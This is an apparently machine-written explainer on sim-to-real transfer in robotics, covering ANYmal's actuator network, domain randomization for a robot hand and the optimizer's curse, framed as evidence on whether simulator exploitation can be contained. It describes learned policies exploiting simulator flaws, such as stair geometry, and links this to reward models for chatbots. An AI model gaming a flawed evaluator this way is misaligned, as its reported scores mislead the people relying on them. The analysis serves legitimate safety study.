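# Successful sim-to-real transfer as evidence that simulator exploitation can be contained

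## What simulator exploitation is and what a successful transfer could show

Sim-to-real transfer is the practice of training a machine's control rule in a computer simulation and then running that rule on the real machine. Roboticists have used it to make four-legged robots walk, to make a robot hand turn a cube and to race small drones. Every simulator they used got some of the physics wrong, and every training procedure searched hard for whatever scored well in that simulator. Such a search can exploit the simulator by settling on behaviour that scores well only because of those errors, but these machines still worked in the real world. AI safety researchers worry about strong optimizers trained against flawed models of the world, and these machines are possible evidence on whether anyone can keep such an optimizer from exploiting the flaws.

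### One robot and its simulator

ANYmal is a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, with twelve motorised joints. To walk, it needs a rule that turns measurements of its body, such as its tilt and joint angles, into a target position for each joint many times a second. Roboticists call this rule the *policy*. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used a small neural network as ANYmal's policy, so changing the network's internal numbers changed how the robot moved.

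*Reinforcement learning* finds good values for those numbers by trial and error. The robot tries a motion, a formula scores it (the score rises when the robot keeps to the commanded speed and drops when its motor commands are jumpy), and an algorithm shifts the numbers towards whatever scored better. On a physical robot this typically takes weeks or months, and a half-trained policy can thrash about and break things. Training in a *simulator*, a program that computes the robot's state an instant later from its present state and latest motor commands, avoids both problems. Hwangbo and colleagues' simulator ran roughly a thousand times faster than real time on an ordinary desktop computer, and training covered about 250 million of these steps in about four hours. They then put the finished policy on the robot with no further training. Roboticists call this *zero-shot transfer*, although the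 team had already used measurements from the real robot to build the simulator.

No simulator matches its robot exactly, and the differences in dynamics, sensing and timing are called the *reality gap*. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists dozens of sources. For example, simulated motors deliver torque the instant a command arrives, simulated limbs never bend, and hardly any simulators model the drop in battery voltage when a robot accelerates. The survey distinguishes the reality gap from the *performance gap*, which is the difference between a policy's score in simulation and its score in reality. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, if the policy does not depend on the parts that differ. For this reason, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues say that a perfect simulator is neither achievable nor required.

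Scores can also mislead because the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing. *Physical AI* (2026) lists an objective gap as the last of four components of the reality gap, meaning that success in simulation is not success in any sense the user cares about. In its example, a robot fitting a part into a hole gets credit once the part reaches the right depth, even if the part would not stay put in a real fixture. More accurate physics would not fix this problem.

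### Being wrong and being exploited

Suppose ANYmal's simulator has the body a kilogram too light. Every gait then does a little better in simulation than on the real robot, which is ordinary model error. Suppose instead that the simulated ground grips a foot too well when the foot lands at one odd angle. A gait that never uses that angle is unaffected. But training tries many gaits, and the ones that use the angle push off harder and score higher, so the algorithm moves towards them. After a few hours the policy depends on a grip that no real floor provides. This is *simulator exploitation*, in which a policy scores well in simulation by relying on something the simulator gets wrong. The simulator may be very accurate on average in both cases, but in the second, training has selected for gaits that benefit from its error.

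Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that people usually fit a simulator to data by minimizing its average prediction error, while a policy's score depends on the errors along the particular path it takes. They note that a simulator can be right in 99% of its predictions and still fail on one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They measure this mismatch with a coverage constant, κ, which is the largest factor by which any policy under consideration visits a situation more often than it appears in the simulator's training data. Their bound on the simulator's error in evaluating a policy is proportional to κ, so a low average error guarantees little when κ is large.

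An experiment on ANYmal D, a version of the same robot, distinguishes the two notions. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained neural networks to predict the robot's motion from recordings of it walking, then trained policies inside those networks. The networks predicted held-out recordings accurately. But the robot never falls in the 10,000 recorded moments, so the networks had no example of a fall to learn from. At most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside the networks ended in a fall. When Singh ran the same policies in a separate physics simulator, they fell in all 80 episodes. The situations these policies reached during training were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recordings than the situations a competent walking policy visits.

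Singh reads this as exploitation, and the distances support that reading, but Singh made the diagnosis after the fact, and the "reality" in the test was a hand-built simulation. A later result in the same preprint is harder to interpret. Singh took a learned simulator in which policies learned to walk and trained it further on data from the test physics, making 18 altered copies. All 18 predicted that physics better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. Nobody showed that exploitation caused those failures, but the failures do show that an engineer cannot tell from a simulator's short-range accuracy whether a policy trained in it will work.

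### Why the highest simulated score is too high

The tendency needs no cunning on the part of the policy. Selection alone produces it. Write $S(\pi)$ for the score of a policy $\pi$ in simulation, $R(\pi)$ for its score on the real robot and $E(\pi)$ for the simulator's error about that policy:

$$S(\pi) = R(\pi) + E(\pi)$$

Training ranks gaits only by $S$. A gait can rank first because it works well or because simulator errors inflate its score, and usually both contribute.

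A short proof makes this exact. Assume that the simulator is fair to each policy taken singly, so that $E(\pi)$ averages zero over the various ways in which the simulator might have been wrong. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that is really best and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest simulated score. By construction $S(\hat\pi) \ge S(\pi^*)$. Now take averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[S(\hat\pi)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[S(\pi^*)] \;=\; R(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[R(\hat\pi)]$$

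So the selected policy's simulator score is too high on average, even though no policy's score is too high on average before selection. The first inequality is strict if the errors sometimes change which policy scores highest. The argument doesn't require the errors to be independent or to have a distribution of any particular shape.

Decision analysts call the effect the optimizer's curse, a name introduced by Smith and Winkler (2006) in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) connects it to overfitting in machine learning, where a model looks better on the data used to select it than on fresh data. In robotics, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it the *simulation optimization bias*. They measure the overestimate relative to the best score that any policy could achieve,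 $\mathbb{E}[S(\hat\pi)] - R(\pi^*)$. From here on, the term means the overestimate of the chosen policy's own score, $\mathbb{E}[S(\hat\pi) - R(\hat\pi)]$, because that is what matters to somebody about to switch on a robot. It is never smaller than their version, because it adds the amount by which the chosen policy falls short of the best one. In their analysis, $R$ is the average score over a family of randomly varied simulators, to which they assume the real robot belongs. Their version of the bias cannot grow as training draws more simulators from that family.

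In the simplest case, all candidates are equally good and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The overestimate is then the expected value of the largest draw, which Smith and Winkler calculate as 0.85 $s$ for three alternatives. It is about 3.2 $s$ for 1,000 candidates and about 4.9 $s$ for a million. If the simulator's estimate of ANYmal's walking speed is typically off by 0.05 metres per second, its estimate for the top-scoring gait will be too high by about 0.16 metres per second with a thousand candidates and about 0.24 with a million.

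In practice, candidates differ in quality and their errors are correlated, both of which reduce the overestimate that selection causes. Two neighbouring gaits use nearly the same motions, so the simulator overrates or underrates them together, and an error that all candidates share cannot affect which one is selected. For candidates of unequal quality, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the overestimate by taking the figure for equal candidates with the same spread of measured scores and multiplying it by the share of that spread that comes from error. Smith and Winkler (2007) likewise find, in their correction to the original paper, that disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. The table shows both effects, each calculated under an invented assumption chosen for convenience.

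| Candidates | Equally good, independent errors | Equally good, errors correlated at 0.9 | Independent errors, real scores varying as much as the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 s | 0.27 s | 0.60 s |
| 1,000 | 3.2 s | 1.0 s | 2.3 s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 s | 1.5 s | 3.4 s |

The numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate the bias for any actual robot. They can be read as reassuring, because a thousandfold increase in candidates makes the overestimate only 50% larger. The winner in the last column is also truly better than the average candidate, by the same amount as the simulator overestimates its performance.

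That reassurance depends on two assumptions that training can violate. The first is that errors follow a normal distribution, whose thin tails keep the growth slow. A physics engine may contain a rare glitch worth far more than five standard deviations, and the result then depends on whether the search reaches it. The second is that gaits are sampled at random. Reinforcement learning instead follows the slope of $S$, which is the slope of $R$ plus the slope of $E$, so it is pushed toward larger errors wherever $E$ has a slope. It is also unclear what number belongs in the left-hand column, because a quarter of a billion simulated steps does not amount to a quarter of a billion policies.

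One could try to rule out simulator exploitation in advance by limiting the simulator's error. If the simulator misjudged no policy's score by more than $\varepsilon$, the selected policy could fall short of the best by at most $2\varepsilon$, however extensive the search. Dann and colleagues use a standard bound that ties $\varepsilon$ to the simulator's worst single-step error. Suppose that each step's reward counts for 1% less than the reward of the step before. To guarantee that $\varepsilon$ is below 1% of the maximum score, the simulator's probability for every set of possible next states must be within 0.0001 of the true probability, in every situation. Hwangbo and colleagues expected errors of up to about 20% in their estimates of how mass is distributed in ANYmal's limbs. They were nowhere near such a guarantee, yet the robot walked, so something more specific than overall accuracy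 must have protected it from simulator exploitation.

### Three things "contained" might mean

Here, *containment* means keeping exploitation small enough that the policy still does its task in reality, not locking a system in. Three different histories fit this definition, and a video of a robot walking is compatible with all of them.

Exploitation may never have arisen. Perhaps the simulator was accurate about everything that mattered for walking, or its errors lowered the policy's reward, or the search stopped before it found errors that raised it. We would learn the most from this case about how optimizers and simulators behave without intervention.

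Another possibility is that exploitation arose and the engineers removed it before deployment. For example, someone sees the simulated ANYmal sliding along on one knee, works out that the friction is wrong, fixes it and retrains the policy. This is ordinary practice. Aljalbout and colleagues' recipe for sim-to-real work ends with testing the policy on the real system, adjusting the simulator based on the result and retraining. A published success may therefore follow earlier attempts that failed. Such a success supports confidence in the repeated process of testing and correction, which requires people who can recognise a bad result and a robot that can fail without unacceptable consequences.

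The last possibility is that exploitation remained but did little harm. When Hwangbo and colleagues commanded a speed of 1.6 metres per second, ANYmal reached 1.58 in simulation and 1.5 on the ground. Some of that 5% shortfall may be exploitation and some ordinary error, but we can't separate them from the two speeds alone. The shortfall did little harm because the robot still ran, but much less exploitation would be acceptable in a task where one failure is fatal.

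Researchers could help distinguish exploitation from ordinary model error by running both the trained policy and a second controller that nobody tuned in that simulator, first in the simulator and then on the robot. Ordinary model error affects both controllers, so a clearly larger drop in the trained policy's performance would suggest exploitation. Most papers report final performance on the robot, which limits how much harm exploitation could have done but doesn't show whether it occurred during training.

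### The inference under test

The reassuring use of these cases can be written as an argument in five steps.

1. The policies were strongly optimized in simulation.
2. The simulators were flawed.
3. The policies worked in reality.
4. So exploitation was contained.
5. The means of containment are available for other optimizers and other environments.

If all five hold, then exploitation by other optimizers, in other environments, is something that people can contain too.

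Premise 1 is true of ANYmal in that the training was long and automatic, but it is less clear that "strongly" means the same here as it would for a more capable system. Training adjusted one small network under a reward that penalised jerky motion, and it ended once the average score stopped improving by a set margin. Few would dispute Premise 2, but the argument needs a stronger version of it, because a flaw tests containment only if training could have found a policy that scored higher by exploiting it.

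Premise 3 needs a standard for "worked", and the step to 4 also requires that unchecked exploitation would have shown up as failure. There is some evidence that failure was possible. Hwangbo and colleagues used the same training procedure with two cruder models of ANYmal's motors, and neither resulting policy managed a single step on the real robot without falling. But exploitation may not have caused these falls. The limbs shook violently, and the researchers suspect delays that the cruder models had missed, which could have ruined a policy that had never exploited anything. Step 4 also doesn't specify which of the three histories took place, and the lesson for other systems differs with each.

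Premise 5 is the most disputed. It is the only premise that extends beyond robots, and no result on a robot can establish it alone. Some researchers assert versions of it. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that people who build software agents on large general-purpose AI models treat unreliability as new, although robotics researchers have studied it for years. They say these developers should adopt remedies from robotics, including training across randomly varied simulators. Their main example is an agent that calls other software on a user's behalf. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the model, the error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when requests came in Chinese instead of English, largely because the model filled in Chinese values where the software expected English ones. This is a gap between test conditions and use, but it is not exploitation,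 because no optimizer had steered towards the mismatch. The paper also doesn't test whether the remedies it proposes can restrain an optimizer.

Dann and colleagues make an equally broad but more mathematical claim. They say that their method for training simulators applies wherever an agent optimizes an imperfect learned model of reality, including the reward models that developers use to train chatbots on human preferences. Their theorems do carry over in form. But the guarantees depend on κ, the coverage constant, and Dann and colleagues acknowledge that if the data miss the states an adversarial policy will visit, "the guarantee is void." For a robot with twelve joints on flat ground, an engineer can at least say what the data would need to cover. In an *open-ended environment*, where nobody can list the relevant states, actions and side effects in advance, it is not obvious what data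 would be sufficient. Someone can therefore fully accept premises 1 to 4 without accepting that the guarantees extend to open-ended environments.

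## Walking robots: replacing the part of the simulator that was wrong

Hwangbo and colleagues kept standard physics for the limbs in ANYmal's simulator and replaced only the motor model. They could not model the motors well enough by hand, so they used a small neural network trained on recordings from the robot. Other teams have since used versions of this method to get ANYmal over rubble and up a mountain, and to control arms whose motors are just as hard to model.

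### Rigid limbs and learned motors

ANYmal's limbs are stiff and turn on good ball bearings, so the textbook equations for rigid bodies predict their motion closely. The motors are harder to model. Software converts the policy's target angle into a desired torque (a turning force), then a current, then a voltage. The electric motor in each joint then turns gears, which load a spring that moves the joint. Several of these stages add delay, and the robot has no sensors for some of the quantities involved. An earlier hand-written model of this kind of motor had nearly a hundred parameters.

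Hwangbo and colleagues' *actuator network* replaces the whole chain. It takes a joint's velocity and position error (the gap between the actual and commanded angles) now, 0.01 seconds ago and 0.02 seconds ago, and outputs the torque at the joint. To collect data, the researchers moved ANYmal's feet up and down in waves, at 1 to 25 cycles per second, and disturbed the robot by hand while it moved. All twelve joints have the same motor, so less than four minutes of recording gave more than a million examples. The wide range of frequencies was necessary because without it, the simulated robot oscillated unnaturally even during training.

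Because the network has only six inputs and one output, a few minutes of varied motion can cover most of what a joint will ever do. κ, Dann and colleagues' coverage constant, should therefore be fairly small. The networks in Singh's audit had a much larger task, predicting 45 measurements of the whole robot from 32 past states and commands. Every network that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell over or stood still. Singh also had far less data, mostly fewer than 10,000 recorded moments, so the larger task may not be the only reason for these failures.

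The team then trained policies on 30 versions of the simulated robot, with masses varied by up to 15% and joint positions and centres of mass by up to 2 centimetres. This is a small dose of *domain randomization*, or training across many simulators whose parameters are drawn at random. The reward also included a penalty for abrupt changes in torque, proportional to

$$\lVert \tau_{t-1} - \tau_t \rVert^2$$

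where $\tau_t$ lists the twelve joint torques at step $t$. The penalty began at 30% of its full strength, so that the robot would learn to move before it learned to move smoothly.

The smoothness penalty made the gait look natural, and Hwangbo and colleagues say it also partly makes up for a weakness in the actuator network. The network's inputs are 0.01 seconds apart, so it may miss anything that happens faster than that. This weakness stayed in the model, but the penalty discouraged the optimizer from exploiting it.

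Transfer also depended on the policy network's activation function, the fixed function each unit applies to its input. The team found that two policies with different activation functions could score alike in simulation but perform very differently on the robot. They chose a bounded function because, by their explanation, functions with no upper limit can let a policy issue very large commands when the robot reaches a state it never encountered in training.

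### Results on the robot

To deploy the trained network, the researchers only had to copy it to ANYmal's onboard computer. They steered the robot with a joystick and pushed it as it walked, and in a five-minute test it did not fail once. At commanded speeds of up to 1 metre per second, its average speed was off by 2.2%, about 1.1 percentage points more than in simulation. A separate policy, trained for speed, ran at 1.5 metres per second, beating the robot's previous record by 25%. It pushed the hardware to its limits, reaching the motors' maximum torque and maximum joint speed.

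A third policy learned to get up after a fall. The team placed ANYmal in nine poses, one of them almost upside down, and it righted itself every time. Nine trials is a small sample, because a policy that failed 28% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all nine.

Developing the policies took a good deal of human work. The recovery policy took about a week, and the team revised its cost function several times, mainly to prevent hard impacts and wildly swinging legs. The cost function for walking took about two days. All of this tuning happened in simulation. The recovery policy worked on its first attempt on the robot, and the team then relaxed its limits on joint speed to bring the success rate up to 100%. The nine-for-nine result therefore includes a correction made after a hardware trial. However, engineers who catch a policy exploiting a simulator don't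 usually respond by loosening a restriction, as the team did here.

The best evidence that little exploitation remained is that the same policies kept working for more than three months without retraining, even though the robot changed. In that time, other researchers' controllers wore the robot down, its weight changed by about 2 kilograms, and it received a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. A policy that depended on a narrow quirk of the actuator network would probably have failed after these changes.

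### Two motor models that failed

Policies trained with either of the two cruder motor models could not take a step. The ideal model assumes that a motor delivers any torque instantly. The hand-built model runs the motor's actual control code with measured parameters, and the team spent more than a week tuning it. Training with each model included the smoothness penalty and the varied bodies, so those two measures were not enough to protect a policy from a bad motor model.

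A deliberately simple model shows how the delays that the researchers suspect could have made the limbs shake. Let $x$ be a joint's distance from where it should be, and suppose the controller pushes it back in proportion to the error it saw $d$ seconds ago, with strength $k$:

$$\dot{x}(t) = -k\,x(t-d)$$

With no delay, the error shrinks for any positive $k$, and a larger $k$ shrinks it faster. With a delay $d$, the error dies away only if $kd < \pi/2$, so a delay of 0.02 seconds requires $k$ to stay below about 79 per second. Above that limit, each correction arrives so late that it enlarges the next swing.

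A simulator without delay gives the training algorithm no reason to stay below the limit, and it may reward exceeding the limit because quicker corrections score better. The shaking looks the same whether or not that reward caused it. If the policy learned to react too quickly because the simulator rewarded it, the failure was exploitation, but if any sensible controller designed without delay would have exceeded the limit, it was ordinary model error.

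A comparison with a second, untuned controller would have helped. ANYmal already had an older, hand-designed controller that walked, but the paper doesn't report running it in either of the failed simulators. The failures most likely came from a model error that optimization made worse, but the experiment doesn't show how much worse.

Later work supports the practical lesson more than the diagnosis. *KlaskTron* (2026) repeated the comparison on a tabletop robot built for competitive games. Policies trained with a learned motor model transferred without domain randomization, while policies trained with randomization and idealized physics did not transfer. The learned model used about twelve and a half minutes of data and took the ten most recent time steps as input, which let it capture the delays. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*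 (2025) likewise lists motor dynamics and communication delays as the main reasons policies trained in simulation fail on real machines.

### Where the motor model was weaker

Hwangbo and colleagues found that the actuator network's average error was 0.740 newton metres on held-out data from the original recordings. On data from the robot running the trained policies, the error was 0.966 newton metres, which is 31% higher. An optimizer would produce a rise like this if it moved the policies towards situations where its model is less accurate.

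But the same tests included the ideal motor model, whose error rose by 62%, from 3.55 to 5.74. The policies in those recordings had never trained against the ideal model, so they could not have learned to exploit it. Their motion must have been harder to predict, perhaps because it was faster and more forceful than the waves in the original data. The actuator network's error was 17% of the ideal model's on the trained policies' data, slightly better than the 21% on the original data. Harder motion could therefore explain most or all of the rise in the network's error, and these numbers give no sign that the policies had learned to exploit flaws specific to the network.

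They do not rule it out either, because an average error has no direction. Exploitation requires errors that favour the policy, such as a simulated motor that pushes harder than the real one just as the robot leaves the ground. One could look for this by multiplying the torque error by the joint's speed and averaging over a run:

$$\overline{(\tau_{\text{predicted}} - \tau_{\text{measured}})\,\dot{\phi}}$$

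A clearly positive result would mean that the simulated motors did work that the real motors did not. If a policy got more of this extra work than an untrained controller did, it might be exploiting the simulator. Hwangbo and colleagues had the recordings needed to calculate this result but report only the size of the error.

One response to weak spots is to record data on the movements the policy produces. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports training a policy with ordinary randomization, running it on the robot, and fitting an actuator network to recordings of the robot walking backwards. The paper suggests that the network probably suits only that one robot. A policy retrained in the corrected simulator may also move in ways that the new data don't cover.

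### Off the laboratory floor

Hwangbo and colleagues' robot walked on flat ground indoors. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) took ANYmal outside without cameras, so it had to feel its way. Their simulator contained only rigid ground, yet the robot crossed mud, snow, rubble and running water. In an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the policy controlled two robots for four 60-minute missions without a failure. The robot also climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres while carrying a 10-kilogram load that the simulator had not included.

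This simulator did not model mud, so a policy could have exploited the omission by relying on firm footholds. Several features of the training made that less likely. The team kept adjusting the terrain so that the robot crossed it only 50 to 90% of the time. They first trained a teacher policy with exact information about the terrain and contact forces, then trained a second policy to copy it using only the robot's recent joint and body motion. The second policy had to infer from that motion whether a foot had slipped or struck something, which is also useful in mud. It could only modify a built-in stepping rhythm, so ANYmal always trotted. This restriction makes the robot less versatile, but it leaves fewer strange motions for the optimizer to find.

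According to Lee and colleagues, simulating the motors realistically and randomizing the physics were not enough on rough ground without these additions. Their policy was still limited, because the robot would walk off a cliff if commanded to.

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) added depth sensors and found a policy exploiting the simulator. They had represented stairs as a height map, a grid that stores one height for each point on the ground. A height map cannot represent a vertical face, so the front of every step sloped slightly. The policy learned to exploit the slope and transferred poorly. The researchers rebuilt the stairs from boxes, which have vertical sides.

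People could remove the exploitation in this case because the failure was visible, the robot survived it, and somebody recognised the faulty geometry. The methods section describes the episode in one sentence, and other teams may have made similar repairs without reporting them. With the simulated stairs fixed, ANYmal completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in 78 minutes, stopping only for a loose shoe and new batteries. Four robots also covered more than 1,700 metres underground without a fall. In controlled tests with ten trials at each height, the robot reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres. When it failed on lower steps, it usually sidestepped the obstacle instead of falling.

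*ANYmal Parkour*, by Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues (2023), shows that surprising behaviour is not always exploitation. They trained separate policies in simulation for walking, jumping, crouching, climbing up and climbing down, and another policy to choose between them. The real robot moved at up to 2 metres per second and climbed obstacles close to a metre high. In narrow places, the choosing policy often selected the jumping skill to turn the robot around. Nobody had designed the skill for that, but it had learned to turn in tight spaces during training. Someone who saw this only in simulation might well have suspected a glitch.

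### Quadrupeds and humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Some robots have become easier to simulate since 2019. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift to powerful motors with low gear ratios, whose torque engineers can control directly through the current. These motors need no spring, which removes much of what ANYmal's actuator network had to imitate. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained a policy for one of these robots, the inexpensive Unitree Go1, in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026). Without further training, the policy ran the robot at 2.0 metres per second, followed speed commands about as well as the manufacturer's controller, and recovered better from large pushes.

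Robots with more complicated gears still need measured corrections. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, mounted an arm on a four-legged robot and rewarded it for throwing a ball as far as possible. They warn that such rewards invite exploitation because nothing ties the policy to a familiar motion. The friction and lag in the arm's gears are hard to model, and the arm has no torque sensors to supply training data. So the team trained a *residual model*, which is fitted to the difference between the simulator's predictions and the real system's behavior. It corrects each simulated torque so that the simulated joint moves like the recorded one. In throwing tests with the arm on a fixed base, the correction brought simulated and real distances closer together than the standard alternatives did, and the real throws went further.

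During development, two links of the arm failed under the load of these movements. Links in a rigid-body simulator never break, so rewarding a policy for distance does not train it to avoid overloading them, and a better motor model would not have helped. Fey and colleagues reinforced the arm, in effect making the robot more like the simulator, and updated the arm's masses in the simulator.

A small amount of data can be enough to correct a simulator. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) adjust a simulator until its overall pattern of joint readings and commands matches the robot's. Using less than five minutes of recordings, this method substantially reduced drift on a real quadruped, even when it walked on two legs. *Contact-UAN* (2026) applies a residual model to the humanoid Unitree G1 and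 tests whether five minutes of walking data are enough for running or whether the model also needs running data.

Results on humanoids are much less uniform, partly because the tasks are harder. Most recent tests require the robot to handle objects as well as stay upright. *SUGAR* (2026) trained a policy purely in simulation and tested it on a real humanoid in six such tasks, with ten trials each. It succeeded in 46 of the 60 trials and failed four of the ten on its worst task. *FetchMan* (2026), which controls a G1 from camera images, succeeded in 73.3% of its hardware trials. It also tested a different vision encoder, the network that turns images into numbers for the policy. That change lowered the success rate from 67% to 42% in simulation, but on the robot the version with the other encoder never completed the full task. This shows that a simulated score can badly understate how much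 a design choice matters, though the drop needn't involve exploitation.

*HuGo* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of selecting programs by their simulated scores. Its designers had a language model write control programs for a G1, took the three with the highest simulated success on each of two tasks, and gave each program 15 trials on the robot. The best program succeeded in 93.3% of trials on one task and 66.7% on the other, close to its simulated rate. Some of the others did worse on hardware than in simulation, as one would expect from this kind of selection. Even the best results may overstate how well those programs work, because the designers used the same hardware trials to identify them.

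Two more projects measured success both in simulation and in the real world. *RESET* (2026) ran fixed control programs on three fixed-base robots and a G1. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compared a humanoid policy trained on simulated demonstrations with one trained on real demonstrations.

| Project | Robot or policy | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RESET* | xTrainer arms | 97% | 73 of 80 (91%) |
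| *RESET* | Dual-arm Franka | 96% | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| *RESET* | ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| *RESET* | Unitree G1 humanoid | 84% | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| *Zero-HLM* | Trained on simulated data | 39% | 35% |
| *Zero-HLM* | Trained on real data | 31% | 40% |

The humanoid in *RESET* lost about 51 percentage points, while no other robot lost more than 6. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) argues that two-legged robots in general are vulnerable because they have long chains of joints and no fixed base, so small modelling errors grow. The success counts alone can't show whether this caused the humanoid's drop.

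The *Zero-HLM* comparison resembles the check that was missing for ANYmal's failed motor models, since one of its two policies had never trained in the simulator. That policy did 9 points better in reality than in simulation, while the simulator-trained policy did 4 points worse. Each policy did better in the setting that supplied its training data. Exploitation would produce this pattern, but familiarity with that setting is the more natural explanation, because both policies learned from demonstrations and neither was trained to maximize its simulated score. The simulator also ranked the two policies in the wrong order, although its success rates were within 10 points of the real ones.

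## Turning a cube in a robot hand: training across many wrong simulators

Hwangbo and colleagues could replace the worst part of ANYmal's simulator because they could record what the motors did. A simulator of a hand turning a block is harder to correct this way, because much of its error lies in brief contacts between the fingers and the block. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (de Bakker, Hejna and colleagues, 2025) notes that policies trained in simulation have done best at walking, partly because engineers can replicate terrain but not how a handled object behaves. In 2018 a team at OpenAI left many of these errors in place and trained one policy across a huge number of simulators, each wrong in a different way.

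### The hand and its simulator

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 20 motors that pull on tendons. They placed a block on its palm and gave the policy a target orientation. Once the block was within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the policy received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row. During training, the policy earned reward for turning the block towards the target and 5 more points for reaching it, and lost 20 points for dropping the block.

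The team called their simulator "a rough approximation of the physical setup". Its motors turn the joints directly, with no tendons, and its fingertips are rigid, while real ones deform. They recorded a few minutes of finger movements and adjusted the simulator until it reproduced them as closely as possible. They still thought a policy trained in this one simulator was unlikely to transfer well.

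They also withheld some of the hand's sensors from the policy. Each fingertip has a touch sensor that measures the pressure of fluid in a small balloon, but the reading also shifts with air pressure and temperature, which would have been difficult to simulate. The joint sensors were noisy and hard to calibrate. The policy instead received the positions of the fingertips and the block from a camera system. This prevented it from exploiting a badly simulated touch signal, but it had to handle the block without a sense of touch.

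### How the randomization worked

At the start of each simulated attempt, the computer drew new values for physical properties from set ranges and kept them until the attempt ended. Most of the ranges were defined as multiples of a default value, often one measured on the real hand.

| Quantity | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 0.95 to 1.05 times the default |
| Masses of the block and the hand's parts | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
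| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 times |
| Damping in the joints | 0.3 to 3 times |
| Strength of the motors' response | 0.75 to 1.5 times |
| Gravity, along each axis | normal error, standard deviation 0.4 m/s² |

The team also added crude versions of effects that the physics engine lacked. In each attempt, every motor had a 50% chance of responding 0.08 seconds late for the whole attempt. The joints had some slack, random forces nudged the block, and the tracking system occasionally lost track of a fingertip for a second. For a version that located the block with ordinary cameras, the team varied the colours, lighting and camera positions in the training images.

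Let $\lambda$ stand for one draw of all these values and $S_\lambda(\pi)$ for the score of policy $\pi$ in the resulting simulator. Training then maximizes the average score over draws:

$$\bar{S}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\left[S_\lambda(\pi)\right]$$

Suppose that a quick flick of the thumb reaches one extra target, worth 5 points, if friction is at least 1.2 times the default, and drops the block otherwise. In a single simulator with friction set too high, the flick gains 5 points, and training will favour it. With friction drawn evenly from 0.7 to 1.3, it works in only a sixth of the simulators, so on average it changes the score by

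$$\tfrac{1}{6}(5) + \tfrac{5}{6}(-20) \approx -15.8$$

and training will discourage it. The averaging has no such effect on an error that all the simulators share. The real hand has screw holes, for example, and the edge of an object sometimes caught in one, but none of the simulators contained them.

Randomization also makes the task much harder to learn. The policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience without randomization and about 100 years to reach the same performance with it. On OpenAI's computers, training took 50 hours instead of an hour and a half.

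### Ten trials per policy

To find out which parts of the training mattered, Andrychowicz and colleagues left some out and ran each resulting policy ten times on the real hand. The last column below shows each policy's total failures (drops and timeouts) across its ten trials, divided by the total rotations attempted.

| Training | Median rotations in a row | Lowest and highest trial | Failures per attempted rotation |
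|---|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 | 1 and 50 | 5% |
| No noise in the observations | 8.5 | 1 and 45 | 6% |
| No memory in the policy | 3.5 | 0 and 15 | 18% |
| No physics randomization | 2 | 1 and 7 | 22% |
| No added effects (delays, slack, random forces) | 2 | 0 and 16 | 22% |
| No randomization at all | 0 | 0 and 6 | 48% |

The team alternated between policies during testing in case the hand changed, except for the policy without memory, which they tested at another time. Each row describes one trained policy, so some of the smaller differences may be luck. Adding observation noise during training made little difference here because the tracking system was very precise. When the policy relied on ordinary cameras, leaving the noise out of training lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

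These results are better evidence of exploitation than ANYmal's falls with cruder motor models. The policies with and without randomization trained in the same physics engine, with no tendons and with rigid fingertips, and then ran on the same real hand. They differed in what training had let them depend on. The policy trained without randomization could depend on exact friction and instant responses, and it failed almost every second rotation on the real hand. However, the comparison doesn't show whether this dependence raised the policy's simulated score, as exploitation would, or whether training just never discouraged it.

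### How much containment a drop from 50 to 13 shows

In simulation, the fully randomized policy reached a median of 50 rotations, the most a trial allowed. On the real hand, the median was 13. This gap makes the real hand look less reliable than it was, because one failure ends a trial. Over ten real trials, the hand attempted 197 rotations and failed nine, a success rate of about 95%.

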